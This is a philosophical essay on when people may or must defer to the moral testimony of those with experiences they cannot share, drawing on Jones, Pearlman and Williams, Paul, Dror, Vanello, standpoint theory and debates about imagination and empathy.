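# Moral deference to people whose experience one cannot share

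## The question and the terms it needs

Moral deference is accepting a moral claim, or acting on it, because someone else said so and not because one sees the reasons oneself. Fileva (2022) observes in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that philosophers have produced a large literature on it over the past two decades or so. Most of them have asked whether a competent adult should ever settle a moral question that way. Some moral questions depend on an experience that the person deciding has not had and perhaps cannot have, such as living under racial contempt, being severely disabled, or being tortured. People who have had such an experience often tell others what follows from it about right and wrong. A narrower question is when those others may take their word for it, and when they must.

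### Two cases

Karen Jones's 1999 article "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" describes the case of Peter. Wiland (1999) retells it in a review, unsure whether Peter is fictitious. Peter has lived for two years in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous vote. Other members have several times vetoed male applicants they judged sexist. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism, but he often fails to recognise them. According to a passage from Jones quoted in Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013), he can pick out flagrant instances, and he can sometimes see a subtler one once somebody explains it, but he is bad at applying the terms to new cases. With some applicants, even explanation fails. He cannot see what the women in the house are pointing to, or he sees it but cannot see it as evidence of sexism. He comes to believe that the threat of a veto is making the house's decisions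 unjust. He thinks he has to be able to endorse what the group decides, so simply trusting the women's judgement seems irresponsible to him, and he moves out.

Jones thinks Peter should have accepted the women's word. In *Reply to Wiland*, part of an exchange with her reviewer, Jones (1999) explains why this matters. Peter left because he wanted no part in unjust decisions. If he had believed the women, he would not have thought the decisions unjust, and he would have stayed. If the women were right, he gave up his home because he mistakenly thought the decisions were unjust.

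The bathroom sign example comes from *Why You Ought to Defer* (Pearlman and Williams 2022). A café owner puts up a sign for an all-gender bathroom showing a whimsical figure, such as a mermaid, an alien, a superhero or a person with two heads. She is cisgender (her gender is the one recorded for her at birth) and means the sign kindly. A non-binary customer, someone who is neither simply a man nor simply a woman, tells her that signs like this are harmful and that she should take hers down, but has no time to explain. The owner takes it down. When an employee asks why, she says it is offensive. When he asks what is offensive about it, she can tell him only that a non-binary customer assured her it was, and that she believes them. Pearlman and Williams think the owner does what she ought to do. They think an owner who has barely heard of non-binary people, and cannot yet follow what the customer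 means, should also take the sign down.

The two hearers respond in opposite ways, and their situations differ. Peter gets explanations he cannot use, while the owner gets none. A mistake would also do more harm in Peter's case. The café would only lose a joke if the customer were wrong, but if the women were wrong, some men would lose a place to live because of a charge they did not deserve, and Peter, by deferring, would have helped cause that.

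### Testimony and deference

Moral testimony is a statement about a moral matter that a speaker offers for a hearer to believe on the speaker's word. For example, "That sign is harmful, take it down" is moral testimony, while "There is a mermaid on the sign" is ordinary testimony. "Speaker" and "hearer" here include people who communicate by writing, signing or any other means. Because testimony need not be spoken, Pearlman and Williams prefer "testifier" and "receiver", which they consider kinder to people with disabilities.

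Moral and non-moral claims are not always easy to tell apart. Wiland doubts that "these men are sexist" is a moral claim. Suppose Peter already holds that treating people differently by sex is wrong unless something special justifies it. He then needs the women's word only for the non-moral fact that an applicant treated the sexes differently, and can draw the moral conclusion from his own principle. Jones had partly anticipated this objection. On her account, sexism is morally unjustified differentiation, so anyone who accepts the charge has accepted a moral judgement. She adds in her reply that almost all our norms for dealing with one another are coded by gender, so no general rule could take Peter from "he treats women differently" to "he is sexist". She seems to be right. A man who holds doors only for women treats the sexes differently, but it takes judgement to say whether he is sexist.

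Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief because someone believes it. "Sustaining" is the important word, because deference depends on what keeps the belief in place. People can even defer to themselves. Howell imagines a person with "moral amnesia" who discovers that he used to think abortion wrong and adopts the belief again for that reason alone.

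Philosophers divide moral deference into pure and impure, a distinction that Pearlman and Williams credit to Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Deference is impure when the speaker has more non-moral information than the hearer. Howell calls this sort "empirical" and gives the example of someone who accepts that eating meat is wrong because they heard it from a person who knows more about which animals can suffer, or about how abstaining affects the market. Deference is pure when speaker and hearer share all the non-moral information. If two friends have read the same studies and agree on everything in them, and one still takes the other's word that eating meat is wrong, her deference is pure. The controversy is mostly about pure deference.

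Hills instead calls moral testimony pure when it comes without reasons. The customer's remark about the sign is pure in Hills's sense, because the customer gives no reasons, but impure in McGrath's, because the customer knows a good deal that the owner does not.

Unshared experience does not fit neatly into McGrath's distinction. Pearlman and Williams discuss only impure deference, because they think members of a marginalised group have more of the relevant non-moral information about how people treat them. That is plausible for the customer, but Peter's case is harder to classify. The women told him at least some of what they had noticed and he could not see it as evidence, so his problem looks more like weak moral perception than missing information. It is also unclear whether knowing how it feels to be treated with contempt counts as non-moral information. If it does, deference to people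 with the experience is impure and avoids most of the usual objections, but those objections apply if that knowledge already includes a grasp of how bad contempt is.

Howell also distinguishes between deferring about how one's existing values apply to a case and deferring in a way that means taking on a new value. Howell finds the second much more troubling. This distinction makes Peter's position look less drastic, because he already opposes sexism and the women would only have been telling him where it occurred.

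Epistemic deference is believing a claim because one trusts the speaker. Actional deference is acting as the testimony directs, whether or not one believes it. Pearlman and Williams illustrate epistemic deference with a customer who believes a plumber's claim that artichoke leaves have broken the waste disposal. In their example of action without belief, a player in a game must defuse a digital bomb while her teammates, who have misread the manual before, read it out to her. With two seconds left they tell her to press the red button, and she does, without believing that they are right. Belief can also come without action. Someone may sincerely accept a local activist's word that one should challenge relatives who make racist remarks, but then let her 90-year-old grandmother's remark pass at Christmas.

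The café owner could likewise take down the sign while privately doubting that it does any harm. Peter could have stayed and let the vetoes stand while keeping his doubts, but that would not have solved his problem, because he objected to taking part in decisions he thought unjust.

### Persuasion, advice and listening

A speaker often changes a hearer's mind without the hearer deferring. Suppose the customer had stayed to explain that the sign puts non-binary people in the company of creatures that do not exist, and the owner had seen the point. She would then believe the sign is harmful for that reason, rather than because the customer said so. Fileva compares testimony in such a case to a ladder that one kicks away after climbing it. She also offers a good test for deference, which is whether the hearer's belief would change if the speaker later changed her mind. If the customer dropped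 her view, an owner who had seen the point could still keep it, while an owner who had deferred would lose her ground for it.

"Taking advice" can mean two different things. Hills means assessing advice critically and then adopting or rejecting it on its merits, which is not deference. Wiland means following advice on trust. He imagines Peter in a different house, which decides by majority vote. A member whom Peter trusts tells him that an applicant seemed a bit sexist, though not clearly enough to be sure, and that it would be wisest to pass the applicant over. Peter votes no because he trusts her judgement about what to do, and Wiland thinks that moral trust is fundamentally this kind of practical trust. Jones answers that advice is only one kind of testimony. An adviser usually has to know a lot about a particular person to say what that person should do here and now, all things considered,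 so advice belongs mainly between people who know each other well, while testimony can pass between strangers. She allows that some matters are so pressing that a speaker can say what anyone should do. The customer who tells the owner to take the sign down knows nothing of her circumstances, so they must be relying on something like that exception.

Listening respectfully requires less than any of this. It means hearing a person out, asking questions in good faith and being ready to change one's mind. Someone can do all of that and still disagree, and Peter may have listened very well, as far as we know from the case. Deference also does not rule out further inquiry. Pearlman and Williams think that after believing the customer, an owner may still read what other people have written about such signs, as long as she is trying to understand the claim and not to undermine it.

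### Experiences that a person cannot share

An experience is morally significant, in a loose sense, when it bears on what is good, bad, right or wrong. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, looks for a stricter standard. She first distinguishes two senses of "experience". One is experience *at* doing something, such as the babysitting or management experience a person lists on a résumé. The other is what she calls an impression, a mental state with a certain content, such as the taste of a wine. She then criticises a proposal from Wiland's later work that moral experience consists in acquaintance with various kinds of pleasure and suffering. Breaking a toe, going to the dentist and losing a loved one are all painful, but she thinks it is a stretch to call them all moral experiences.

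The case for deference doesn't need the stricter notion. Grief may not be a specially *moral* experience, but a widow may still know something about its first months that bears on what her employer owes her. She has knowledge of what it is like, meaning the knowledge of an experience that a person gains by undergoing it. McGrath's two senses do help with Peter, though. The women in his house plausibly have both kinds of experience: they know how sexist treatment feels, and they have had years of practice at spotting it. The practice may matter more when they judge an applicant. Jones herself required only that some people have, "through social location or choice", richer experience with certain moral problems (quoted in Chamberlain 2024, *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*).

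Most of the published examples concern oppressed or marginalised people. Chamberlain's own comes from a men's prison in south-east England, where he taught a ten-week philosophy course in 2022. A prisoner he calls Nick told him that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years in prison, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, though he would not have thought it so serious himself. He also lists examples from the philosopher David Borman, including deferring to old people about whether it is worse to die young, and to people with Down syndrome and their families about the value of a life with the condition.

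The question applies to much more than oppression. A patient who has been through two rounds of chemotherapy may say that a third is not worth having. A woman may say that severe sickness in pregnancy is far worse than the nuisance her manager thinks it is. Bereaved parents have views on how hospitals should break the news of a death, and survivors of torture have views on what a state may do to a prisoner. Some of these speakers are socially powerful, so any reason to take their word has to come from what they went through.

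"Cannot share" also covers three different positions. A person may simply not have had the experience, as most people in their twenties have not yet lost a parent. She may be unable to have it in practice. A visitor who teaches in a prison could in principle serve a long sentence but is not going to, and nobody should undergo torture to learn what it is like. Or she may be unable to have it at all. No one who grew up hearing can find out first-hand what it is to have been deaf from birth, and no one can swap childhoods with a person who grew up under racial contempt. The same experience can put different people in different positions. A woman of 25 who has never been pregnant may yet be, an infertile woman cannot in practice, and a man cannot at all, though medicine may one day change that. The difference affects how badly a hearer needs to defer, because someone who merely has not had an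 experience can sometimes wait for it or seek it out, while someone who can never have it must rely on imagination and other people's word.

### What the speaker may be claiming

People who report on an experience rarely stop at the report. Imagine a man whose interrogators kept him awake for a week. He might make claims of four kinds:

- **What it was like.** By the fourth day he could not tell voices in the room from voices in his head.
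- **How bad it was for him.** It was worse than the beatings, and he would have chosen the beatings.
- **That it was a wrong.** It was torture, whatever the government called it.
- **What should be done.** The law should forbid it without exception, even in an emergency.

This sorting is meant to organize the discussion, not to serve as a finding about moral language, and real remarks can fit more than one category. Borman's example of a first-personal moral claim, "that's demeaning to me", reports both a harm to the speaker and a wrong. The customer in the café is claiming a harm, perhaps also a wrong, and certainly that the sign should come down. The women in Peter's house claim that the applicants are sexist and, by vetoing them, that the house should turn them away. Nick moves directly from a plain fact about eggs to a claim of injustice.

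Peter and the café owner, then, hear little about what the experience was like, though that is the subject on which a speaker seems most likely to know more than a listener. Someone could accept everything the interrogated man says about sleeplessness and still oppose the ban without exceptions because of emergencies, about which he may know no more than anyone else. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about how far down the list his authority extends.

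### The argument for deference

The reasoning behind both cases can be reconstructed as a single argument, though Jones relies on different parts of it than Pearlman and Williams do. Peter rejects the third premise because he thinks it irresponsible to adopt someone else's moral judgement. A more suspicious man might instead have doubted the fourth, wondering whether these particular women were good judges of applicants. The premises alone support a permission to defer better than a duty to defer. A duty requires a further premise about why refusing would be wrong, for instance that the hearer would probably go on to do wrong, or, as Pearlman and Williams hold, that refusing would show the speaker disrespect.

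1. Undergoing certain experiences teaches a person something of moral weight.
2. People who have not had the experience cannot supply that knowledge by imagining it.
3. A person may accept a moral claim, or act on it, on someone else's word.
4. Hearers can identify people who have had the experience and can rely on what they say about it.

When a moral question depends on an experience that a person cannot share, that person may defer to those who have had it, and sometimes must.

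## What having the experience teaches about right and wrong

The first premise is that people learn something that bears on right and wrong by having certain experiences. Philosophers of mind have argued for more than forty years about what people learn from a new experience, but their favourite examples have nothing to do with morality.

### Mary sees red

Frank Jackson introduced the best known of these examples in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, studying the world on a black-and-white screen. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what light a ripe tomato reflects and how that light affects the eye and brain. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought she would plainly learn what it is like to see red. She already had all the physical facts, so he concluded that some facts are not physical.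 He later gave up that conclusion, but philosophers still argue about the example.

David Lewis replied in "What Experience Teaches" (1988) that Mary gains abilities rather than learning a new fact. She can now remember seeing red, imagine seeing it, and recognise it. Lewis thought that knowing what an experience is like consists in having these abilities, so it is closer to knowing how to ride a bicycle than to knowing the height of a mountain. Critics such as Michael Tye have objected that a person can have the knowledge without the abilities. Someone looking at a particular shade of red knows what it looks like, even if a minute later she could neither picture that exact shade nor find it on a paint chart.

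The case for deference holds whether Jackson's original view or Lewis's is correct. If Jackson's is correct, the patient who has been through two rounds of chemotherapy knows a fact about the treatment that her oncologist may not know. If Lewis's is correct, she can recall what the weeks after an infusion were like and weigh them against the extra months a third round might bring, which the oncologist can't do. Lewis's view even gives the oncologist a special reason to rely on her. A speaker can often pass on a fact by stating it, but the patient can't pass on her ability by describing it, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description. She can only tell the oncologist what she concludes by using it, such as that a third round would not be worth it.

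The Mary case does not support the moral part of the premise, though, because how people ought to treat each other does not depend on what red looks like.

### Experiences that change the person

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* brought the discussion closer to moral life. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what that type of experience is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and also changes their sense of who they are. Tasting durian for the first time teaches something new but leaves most people much as they were. Having a first child usually meets both conditions, and suffering a violent attack may too. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, stresses that Paul means types of experience. Each cup of coffee is trivially a new experience, but the thousandth does not teach anyone what coffee is like.

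Paul was mainly concerned with choice. If a couple cannot know what having a child will be like for them, and having one will change what they care about, they can't decide by predicting how much they would enjoy it. Her account is also relevant to testimony, because a parent has experienced life before and after the change, while a childless friend has experienced only life before it. But a change in what someone cares about is not necessarily knowledge. A man who comes home from a war convinced that civilian life is trivial has changed, but he may or may not have learned something true. Anyone who says that an experience taught a moral truth therefore has to say what the truth is and how the experience revealed it.

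The experience of mistreatment may add at least four things: better evidence and attention, emotional knowledge, knowledge of how bad the mistreatment is, and an understanding of what it is to live afterwards as its victim.

### More evidence and better-trained attention

Standpoint theory is the view that people in oppressed positions can learn some things about society more readily than other people can. In *At the Cost of Solidarity*, Casey (2021) traces the view back to Hegel, who suggested that a slave's position reveals more about the relation between master and slave than the master's does. Marx developed a similar idea about the working class, and in the 1970s feminists began to apply it to women.

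Versions of standpoint theory differ, but *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole 2023) and *That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton 2024) agree on its main claims. What people know depends partly on their social position. Marginalised people have some advantages in understanding the society that marginalises them. These advantages do not amount to a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how oppression works that people have to achieve, usually together. Tilton adds that at least some research should start from the lives of the marginalised. In an earlier article, Toole states the first claim more exactly: whether someone is in a position to know certain propositions depends on some social facts about her.

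Toole borrows from the philosophy of disagreement to explain the advantages. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have seen the same bill and are equally good at sums, neither has more reason to trust her own answer than the other's. If one has drunk too much wine, or never looked at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. So a person has an epistemic advantage on a question if she has more of the relevant evidence or handles it better.

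Marginalised people may have more evidence than others, because people mistreat them to their faces and because, as Tilton notes, citing the philosopher Quill Kukla, bigots tend to hide their bigotry from people who are not its targets. They may also handle the evidence better, because people who meet the same pattern repeatedly build up what Kukla describes as habits of attention. People with little power also have to anticipate how powerful people will see things, while powerful people can mostly ignore the perspectives of those with less power. Tilton adds that stereotypes of Black women clash with what Black women know about themselves and each other, which gives them evidence that the stereotypes are false. Marginalised people also have a motive to look further, because the social order harms them.

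This is a good account of the women in Peter's house, and it also applies to cases that don't involve oppression. Boey (2020), in *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference*, argues that moral expertise in a particular area typically comes from experience with the concrete world, and denies that moral philosophers are the best candidates for it. On that view, a hospice nurse might judge what doctors owe the dying better than a professor of ethics would.

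Still, much of this advantage comes from being present often enough. A man who spent ten years watching colleagues talk over his sister could pick up much of the same evidence and some of the same habits. Toole accepts that people outside a group can get evidence of its oppression from testimony or observation. So this candidate gives a good reason to consult the people concerned, but others could learn most of what they know in this way if they made the effort.

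### What emotions reveal

In 1988, Uma Narayan held that an important part of what oppressed people know comes from, and partly consists in, their emotional responses to oppression. Suppose a manager makes a joke about accents, and everyone laughs except the one employee who has an accent. She may recognize through her humiliation that the joke had a target.

Vanello argues, following several philosophers of emotion, that emotions evaluate what they respond to. This is a reply to sceptics who might say that humiliation is a feeling and tells her only about herself. Someone angry at a remark takes it to be offensive, and people usually stop being angry when they find out that they misheard. Unlike a headache, which isn't about anything, anger can be mistaken, so an angry person can also defend it by pointing to features of the remark, such as the words the speaker chose.

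This seems right but incomplete. When the employee explains why the joke humiliated her, she points to things her colleagues can then see too. Without her feeling, no one in the room may have noticed them, but her colleagues can accept her reasons without sharing the feeling. A stronger claim would be that her emotion gives her some knowledge that she cannot convey by explaining it. This question remains open. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Walter and Mossner (2026) ask whether oppression brings a specifically affective advantage.

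### How bad it is

Lidal Dror criticizes most claims that oppressed people have special knowledge, but he grants that they have what he calls the "negative affect advantage". According to Vanello, Dror means that people who suffer oppression know whether a particular experience hurt them. Dror thinks the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more here than exactly what the hurt feels like.

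The concession is bigger than it sounds, because many moral questions depend on how much something hurts. A manager who thinks of sickness in pregnancy as a nuisance will see no injustice in refusing an employee time off. He may have good principles about what employers owe seriously ill staff, and lack only the knowledge that she is seriously ill. The interrogated man found sleeplessness worse than the beatings. Someone who has suffered neither could easily think the beatings were worse, since only beatings leave marks.

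Knowledge of this kind also fits an ordinary view of moral reasoning, in which the manager takes the employee's word for how bad her sickness is and then applies a principle he already holds. If "how bad" means how much she suffers, his deference is impure in McGrath's sense. If it means how much weight her suffering should have against the needs of the business, she is making a moral judgement, and her sickness alone does not make her an expert on that.

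Whether something is bad for a person is also a separate question from whether it wrongs them. Chemotherapy can be dreadful without wronging anyone, and a thief who secretly takes a small sum from a rich man's account wrongs him even if the man never finds out.

### Living as someone who was wronged

Vanello thinks the experience of suffering a wrong can teach something about the wrong itself. He starts from how people treat Holocaust survivors. Historians know things about the Holocaust that a survivor may not, such as how far it grew out of antisemitism already widespread in Europe, and Vanello calls their contribution essential. But he finds it implausible that their accounts could simply replace a survivor's testimony. Survivors can say what it means to lead a life partly defined by the camps, and he thinks that inflicting such lives on people was part of the evil.

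The comparison is suggestive, but other explanations are available. A court wants a survivor because she saw what happened. A school may invite one because pupils will remember her when they have forgotten the textbook, or because listening to her is a way of honouring her. None of this requires her to understand the wrong in a way the historian can't. Vanello therefore needs an argument, and its core has four steps:

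1. A victim of a serious wrong has to fit it into the story of her life, and doing so is painful.
2. This pain is part of what makes the act wrong.
3. Someone who understands what it is like to endure the pain therefore understands part of the wrongness.
4. Only victims of that kind of wrong have to endure it, so only they have this understanding in full.

He illustrates the first step with Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University, whose story the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller recorded. An eminent scientist in Wood's laboratory repeatedly touched her and made sexual gestures, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her against her will. She started taking the stairs, developed pains in her back and neck, and her right thumb went numb. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and left after eight years. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an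 official asked why she had left. She was too ashamed to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed.

Vanello supposes that Wood also suffered from having to rebuild her picture of herself to include the fact that a man had harassed her. Brownmiller's account does not say so directly, but it is plausible, since many survivors of assault describe something similar. Vanello calls this activity autobiographical reflection, which means organising one's experiences into a personal history and so into a sense of self. He thinks this is what Paul meant by an experience that changes the person.

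The argument depends mostly on the second step. A woman who loses the use of her legs in a rockfall that nobody could have prevented also has to rebuild her picture of herself, and it may hurt as much as anything Wood went through, but nobody has wronged her. So the pain of rebuilding cannot by itself make an event a wrong. Vanello can reply that he called the pain only an aspect of the wrongness, and that Wood, unlike the woman in the rockfall, had to come to terms with how another person had treated her. That reply seems fair. It means that the victim's understanding adds to an account of why harassment is wrong, but cannot replace the rest of the account, which includes the fact that the scientist abused his position and ignored Wood's wishes.

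### Why it might be about the wrong and not only the feeling

Vanello has a reply to critics who accept all this but say that victims learn only about their own suffering. It begins with Mary. Jackson took her to discover a quale, an intrinsic property of her experience that does not represent anything outside it. Many philosophers of perception now think she also discovers something about objects such as roses, namely what it is for them to look red. Vanello applies the same thought to parents. A new mother who tries to explain what having a child is like will talk about how precious the baby is. If she could mention only her own sensations, she would struggle to explain it.

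Victims likewise explain their experience by describing what happened to them. Wood could not have made her shame and fear intelligible without mentioning the lift, the force the scientist used and the job she gave up. Anyone could have recorded these objective features of what happened, but Vanello argues that they justify her feelings only when described in evaluative terms. "She left her job" is a fact about employment, and it becomes part of what the scientist did to her when she sees it as a loss that his behaviour forced on her. Her evaluation is part of the experience, and it is also about the event.

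He then extends the argument to the origin of moral concepts. Before the feminist movement of the 1960s and 1970s, women had no established term for sexual harassment. On an account that Vanello takes from Miranda Fricker and others, women with similar stories met, compared what they had felt and what had provoked it, and gradually worked out what the cases had in common. The resulting concept refers to objective features of men's behaviour, and anyone can now learn and use it. Vanello thinks victims brought to this process a special ability to draw a general understanding of a wrong from the effort to make sense of their own lives, though not all victims have this ability. He quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who says that people who have suffered evil are all equally qualified to attest to their suffering but far from equally able to explain it to others.

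Wood's trouble in finding words bears on an older dispute about whether experience can be a source of knowledge. Casey recounts a 1991 objection by the historian Joan Scott, who argued that language and concepts shape people's experiences. Feminists who treated women's experience as beyond question were therefore, in Scott's view, also taking for granted the category "woman", which they meant to challenge. The philosopher Johanna Oksala replied that concepts shape experience without wholly producing it. Otherwise, there would have been no experiences of oppression before people had words for them. Oksala's position seems stronger, because Wood was taking the stairs to get away from what the scientist was doing even though she had no name for it. Scott's objection still counts against anyone who thinks that experience is enough for a complete moral judgment, because Wood lacked the concept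 she needed to say what was wrong.

### The case that anyone can know

Dror's 2023 article "Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?" challenges the first premise most directly. He holds that oppression is wrong largely because of objective features of how people are treated, such as unequal treatment and constraints on their freedom. A law that bars women from owning property is unjust because of what it does, and would still be unjust if every woman in the country had grown used to it. If he is right, anyone who studies the law can see that it is unjust.

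Dror supports this with a variation on the Mary thought experiment. Jane is a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who, by stipulation, knows all the descriptive and normative facts about the oppression of Black people in the United States. Dror grants that she does not know what a Black woman's emotions feel like when she faces discrimination, but he finds it implausible that Jane therefore understands how American racism works any less well. According to Vanello, Dror thinks outsiders can in principle acquire every ability that matters here: justifying beliefs about oppression, identifying its subtler forms, recognising it in new settings, and drawing good inferences about it.

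The example of Jane helps Dror less than it seems to, because he stipulates that she knows all the normative facts, and the dispute is about whether a person could learn them all without the experience. If living under contempt is the only way to learn fully how bad it is, and how bad it is counts as a normative fact, then a person like Jane could not exist. Still, a defender of the first premise has to name something Jane would get wrong, and it is hard to think of anything about how racism works that she would be mistaken about.

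Toole's challenge is friendlier, because she defends standpoint theory. She distinguishes the advantages that come with a social position from the more reliable knowledge that comes with a standpoint. People reach a standpoint through consciousness-raising, which means meeting in groups, finding what their experiences have in common and asking what in their social position explains it. She compares this to professional training. A doctor and a patient can read the same file listing anxiety, a racing heart and a flushed face, but the doctor can draw conclusions that the patient can't. Similarly, someone who has learned the word "colourism", for prejudice in favour of lighter skin, starts to notice which Black actresses appear on magazine covers.

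If consciousness-raising is training, experience is not enough without it, since many people suffer an injustice and see it as natural. People who have not had the experience can also take the training. Toole concludes that being marginalised is necessary for some of the advantages of social position, but neither necessary nor sufficient for the knowledge that a standpoint brings. She allows that outsiders may never have the "phenomenal experience" of oppression, meaning how it feels.

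Tilton argues that denying this does political harm. She criticises the thesis that socially dominant people can never escape serious ignorance about oppression they do not suffer. She thinks some standpoint theorists are committed to it because they hold that only marginalised people can achieve the relevant standpoint and that nobody can gain its important insights in any other way. She finds the thesis in *Down Girl*, Kate Manne's 2018 book on misogyny, where Manne explains that she concentrates on women in positions like hers because she would inevitably handle a wider subject badly.

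Her counterexample involves two white feminists of the 1970s. Brownmiller argued in 1975 that rape was a means of social control, but she also relied on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, and the Black philosopher Angela Davis criticised her for it. Brownmiller's race helps to explain her ignorance but did not make it unavoidable, because the historian Gerda Lerner had already attacked the myth in 1972 and had seen its connection to the myth that Black women are promiscuous.

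Tilton calls the thesis an excuse. People who believe it can stop trying to understand, escape blame for not understanding, and get credit for modesty. Casey makes a similar complaint about the idea that nobody can communicate lived experience to people who have not had it. He thinks this idea gives people no reason to try, and so undermines solidarity. The worry applies to deference in particular, since a person who says "I could never understand, so I'll take your word for it" may just be avoiding the effort of understanding. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole connect current calls for deference to marginalised people with an old objection that standpoint theory wrongly reifies differences.

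Lerner's case is strong, but it has limits. She saw that a widespread belief was false and that it served a purpose, which she could establish with documents and good sense. It does not follow that she knew what it was like to live as a Black woman among people who held that belief. Tilton doesn't claim that she did, and treats that knowledge as less important than understanding how oppression works.

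### Vanello's reply

Vanello agrees that outsiders can acquire all the abilities on Dror's list, and he does not claim that victims know more about oppression overall. He says only that the list omits the ability to draw a general understanding of a wrong from having to live with it.

Vanello also thinks Dror can separate the feeling of oppression from the facts about it only by treating the feeling as a quale. In discussing the negative affect advantage, Vanello asks how a victim's hurt is related to the wrong that causes it. If the wrong merely causes the hurt, victims are like smoke alarms, which go off reliably when there is smoke but understand nothing about it. Vanello finds that an unappealing picture of people who think about what was done to them. If the hurt is instead an evaluation that the event can justify, then the victim's experience is already about the event, and Dror cannot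 treat it as separate from knowledge of the wrong.

Dror could accept the second option without giving up much. If the scientist's behaviour justified Wood's shame and anger, a colleague who learned what he had done could see that those feelings were justified without ever having felt them. Vanello has shown that victims' experience can be experience of the wrong, but he says himself that experience is not the only way to know about it.

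His reply to Toole is more persuasive. He accepts the idea of training but asks where the training comes from. Outsiders can now learn to recognise sexual harassment because women who had suffered it worked out what it was. He suggests thinking of such people as moral trainers. Outsiders can be trainers too, but victims can teach some things that outsiders can't. Victims' authority is limited to the particular wrong they know about. So an outsider needs their word most when a wrong is new to public discussion and the training does not exist yet. In 1970 Jane could not have taken a course on sexual harassment, and the café owner who has barely heard of non-binary people is in a similar position.

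Vanello agrees with his critics about excuses. Since outsiders can learn so much, they remain responsible for what they fail to learn, and he thinks his account strengthens their duty to seek out people who can teach them.

### What experience bears on most directly

The interrogated man made four kinds of claims, and his week without sleep supports some more than others. It bears most directly on what the sleeplessness was like, and nearly as directly on how bad it was for him. Dror, Toole and Tilton all allow that victims may know how oppression feels, and Dror expressly grants that they know whether they were hurt.

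The man's experience is part of the evidence about whether what was done to him was wrong. If Vanello is right, the man also understands an aspect of the wrong that others grasp only partly, because he has had to live as someone whom other people treated this way. But whether it was wrong also depends on consent and purpose, which an outsider can judge as well as he can. A soldier who volunteers for a week without sleep as part of his training may hear the same voices in his head, but nobody has tortured him. Experience may also help when a wrong is hard to spot, as it was for Peter, but it then helps by giving people practice at noticing, and they can get some of that practice in other ways.

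Experience usually bears least on what should be done, because that depends on other people's interests and on what would happen if the rule changed. It bears more when less else is at stake. Toole gives the example of a designer without disabilities whose job is to make a city block accessible. The aim is already settled, so when a wheelchair user says that a slope is too steep to manage, she has more or less said what to do about it. The café sign is similar, because there is so little reason to keep it up. The interrogated man knows better than almost anyone what his ban would prevent, but he would need other evidence to show what its drawbacks might be.

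## Whether imagination and empathy can replace the experience

The second premise is that people cannot learn by imagining an experience what they would learn by having it. If they could, they would have little need to defer. The manager who thinks of sickness in pregnancy as a nuisance could learn what his employee knows by imagining three months of it. Pearlman and Williams doubt that people can usually do this. They describe us as limited moral agents with access to only some experiences, and they think deferring is often the only practical way to get moral information about the rest. Other philosophers are more confident in imagination, and psychologists have tested some of what it can do.

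### Imagining and asking

Advice to "put yourself in her shoes" is ambiguous. A manager whose pregnant employee is sick may imagine himself in her place, with his own body, habits and history. He remembers answering email all through a bad stomach bug and concludes that she can manage too. Or he may try to imagine being her. Then he also has to imagine that she doesn't know when the sickness will end, is frightened for the baby, started the job in March, and suspects her boss doesn't believe her. He needs to know these things before he can imagine them, and he has to set aside any reactions of his own that she would not share.

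He can also ask her. Asking gives him facts he did not have, while imagining draws only on those he already has, though people often treat asking as part of empathy. If he imagines the past weeks using her answers, he may see for himself that she ought to have time off, but he has still taken her word about the sickness. A lot of successful empathy is probably like this. In such cases, imagination can spare a hearer from taking a moral claim on trust, but it still depends on the speaker's testimony about the experience.

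### Memories and their weight

In his 1990s essay "Moral Deference", Laurence Thomas denied that imagination can give anyone another person's memories or the weight those memories have for that person. He concluded that outsiders owe deference to people who have suffered certain injustices. According to Sodoma's *Testimony of Oppression and the Limits of Empathy* (2024), Thomas thinks that the way society shapes members of oppressed groups gives them a different "emotional configuration" from other people.

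For example, a colleague tells two new employees, one white and one Black, how articulate they are. The white employee hears a compliment. The Black employee has heard the same remark from a teacher, two former bosses and a stranger on a train. The white employee can imagine the remark, and even imagine having heard it many times, but she has no such memories to come back to her when the colleague speaks. The Black employee remembers the earlier remarks without trying, and feels again what they felt then.

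Some philosophers are more optimistic about imagination. In "What Imagination Teaches" (2020), Amy Kind defends imaginative scaffolding, her term for building up an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones. Someone who has never been to prison may have spent weeks in a hospital ward, shared a room with a person she disliked, and attended a school that controlled when she could eat. By combining and altering these memories, she may get some way towards imagining a prison sentence.

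Yuri Cath began a 2019 article on testimony with a puzzle. Philosophers often say that nobody can learn what an experience is like from a book, yet people read books such as Karl Marlantes's *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently to learn exactly that. Cath's solution depends on what we mean when we say that someone knows what an experience is like. On his account, a reader could know something of what war is like without knowing it as a veteran does.

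Casey separates the claim that some people have first access to certain knowledge from the claim that they cannot pass it on. He accepts the first and rejects the second. He notes that Wilhelm Dilthey, the German philosopher who first developed the notion of lived experience, was interested in it because he believed art, especially literature, could put it into a form others could share. Casey explains that the dispute matters for deference because if knowledge from lived experience were both privileged and impossible to communicate, outsiders would simply have to accept what marginalised people said about the social world.

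Kind, Cath and Casey seem right that imagination can give people some understanding of an experience they haven't had. Still, a reader of Marlantes learns about war from Marlantes, so the book supports the view that testimony can be rich, but not that people can do without it. People who use scaffolding also cannot easily tell when it has gone wrong. A hospital stay resembles a prison sentence in its boredom and lack of privacy, but nurses, unlike prison guards, want the patient to leave. Someone who overlooks that difference will have a vivid but mistaken idea of prison, and may be surer of it because it is vivid.

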